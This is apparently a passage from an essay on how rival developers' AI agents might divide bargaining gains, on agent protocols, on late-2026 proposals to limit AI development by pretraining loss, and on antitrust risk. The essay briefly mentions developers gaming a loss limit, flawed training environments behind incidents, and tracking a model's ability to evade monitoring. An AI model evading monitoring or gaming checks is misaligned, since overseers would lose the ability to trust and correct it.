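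The next table compares several advantages, again with 10 units to divide and both parties valuing money in proportion to its amount. It adds a third rule, which divides the money as evenly as possible and ignores outside offers. Developer A's share is listed first.

| Situation | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Even division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an advantage | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A has an outside offer of 4 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
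| B can use at most 4 | 6, 4 | 7.14, 2.86 | 6, 4 |
| B can use at most 4, and A has an outside offer of 4 | 7, 3 | 7.6, 2.4 | 6, 4 |
| B can use at most 4 and has an outside offer of 2 | 6, 4 | 6.4, 3.6 | 6, 4 |

A developer with many deployed agents will often have good outside offers, because its agents can deal with one another if talks with a rival's agent fail. A company that controls an operating system, a browser or a marketplace can also worsen its rivals' alternatives by shutting their agents out. If A's control of a platform deprives B of an outside offer of 2, and neither has a cap, A's share rises from 4 to 5 under both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. These advantages give A a reason to oppose the even division, which gives it nothing for its stronger alternatives, but no reason to prefer one of the other two rules.

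Speed doesn't appear in any of the three formulas, but it could change their inputs. A fast agent can collect outside offers from many sellers before a slow one has finished with its first, and it is more likely to win a commitment race. The most capable models aren't necessarily fast or cheap. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the leading model takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task on the index, compared with $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, nobody would use it to bargain over a $10 purchase. Kan and colleagues think many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. The company with the best model may therefore supply agents mainly for large negotiations, while cheaper agents handle most of the small ones.

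The developers' ignorance therefore makes some choices easier to agree on than others. Large companies can already guess that they will have better outside options than small ones, and can argue for a rule that rewards those options. Developers find it much harder to predict whose agents will have caps more often, which determines whether Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky is better for them. They could probably agree on one of those two rules now, but a proposal to ignore outside offers would divide large companies from small ones.

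### What agent protocols leave open

Developers have already agreed on several technical standards for agents. All the protocols in this table date from 2024 and 2025.

| Protocol | Written by | What it standardizes |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | How an AI application connects to tools and data |
| Agent2Agent | Google | How agents describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another |
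| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, with payment companies and other partners | How an agent proves what its user authorized it to buy |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | How an agent completes a purchase from a merchant |

None of the four protocols specifies how agents should divide gains. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, for example, a user can sign a digital mandate that lets an agent spend up to $200 on running shoes. If the seller would accept as little as $100, the mandate doesn't specify whether $120 or $180 is a fair price, or what the agents should do if they insist on different prices. An agent can follow all four protocols and still lose the deal. The mandate may even weaken the buyer's position if the seller's agent can see the $200 limit.

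Rivals quickly adopted the first of these standards, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support the following spring. Choosing a shared message format is close to a game of pure coordination, because a company that adopts a competitor's format loses little and its products work with more tools. The protocols are therefore weak evidence that the same companies could agree on how to divide money.

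But they have created places where developers could discuss it. In June 2025, Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which began with the Model Context Protocol from Anthropic, a coding agent from the payments company Block, and a format from OpenAI for giving instructions to coding agents. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Bloomberg joined those three companies as its leading members. The new foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project's maintainers decide technical questions. The members could start a project on cooperation rules, but the board could not add a rule to the Model Context Protocol on its own or make members train their agents to follow one.

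### Rule-making on the pace of development

In late 2026 the leading developers, with partial knowledge of where they stood, began to discuss a different kind of rule, on how fast to develop more capable AI. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies in very different positions could all accept these commitments, which concern how each one manages its own risks.

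The next step was to choose a number to limit. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki wants developers to use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 2.3 in this case. A lower loss means better prediction. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

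Pachocki chose this measure because most of what AI can do draws on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict data. OpenAI also published its own results as a first step. Pachocki acknowledged that these would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman likewise called for developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

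Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the proposal a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's losses in return and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply.

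Kaplan also argues that a developer could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

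thezvi (2026) had already made some of these criticisms publicly in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointing out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss just below GPT-4's level would therefore have done little to slow the company while its models improved enormously. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has again contributed much of the progress. thezvi still considers perplexity worth tracking and praises OpenAI for publishing the data. The essay also quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation.

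The stated disagreement is about which measure best tracks danger. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, this is a conflict of theories, which evidence could resolve but keeping the companies from knowing their own positions would not. OpenAI and Anthropic produced some evidence within two weeks by publishing data that developers usually keep secret.

The choice of measure would also affect the companies differently. A limit on loss restrains a company that relies on pretraining more than one that relies on reinforcement learning, while a limit on finished capability applies equally to both. Each company knows its own mix of methods and unreleased models. But the two can't compare their published curves to see which would reach a common limit first because, as thezvi notes, loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, which both vary between companies. They could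 remove this uncertainty by having one evaluator test all their models on the same text. If they agreed on a limit before seeing the results, each would still be unsure whom it would restrain first. Once they had seen the results, the company closest to the limit would have a reason to argue for a looser one.

Even a well-chosen limit would need monitoring, because a company that secretly exceeded it could gain a lead, whereas a cooperation rule largely enforces itself. The two kinds of agreement also pose different risks to the public, since a limit on loss can fail by measuring the wrong thing even if every company obeys it.

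### Antitrust law

Competitors may also face legal trouble for agreeing at all. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The claims are unproven, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any joint commitment.

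A cooperation rule might attract more suspicion than a safety limit because it affects prices. If a seller would accept $100 for a product and a buyer would pay up to $200, a rule that divides the gain equally sets the price at $150. If rival developers agreed that all their agents would follow this rule, an opponent could describe it as an agreement among competitors about what their customers will pay. The developers could answer that the rule treats buyers and sellers alike and lets more deals succeed. That answer would be much weaker if the rule gave sellers 70% of every gain.

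Companies could reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit or a rule on its own. American law on price fixing concerns agreements, so companies that independently make the same choice face less risk than companies that promise each other to make it. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, the companies would adopt their limits individually. Acting individually works better for a cooperation rule than for a limit on development, because an agent has a reason to follow whatever rule its counterparts follow, even without a promise. But the first company to announce a rule would probably choose the one it liked best.

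Antitrust law also affects when developers should negotiate. Side payments can save an agreement after the parties learn their positions, but the developers' lawyers are likely to forbid payments between competitors. If developers can't compensate one another, they have more to gain by agreeing before any of them needs compensation. But the law also discourages the private talks in which they might reach such an early agreement. They could instead negotiate in public, through a standards body open to customers and smaller companies, or at a government's invitation. A public process would be easier to defend in court, but it would be slower, which would give the largest developers time to work out which draft favored them.
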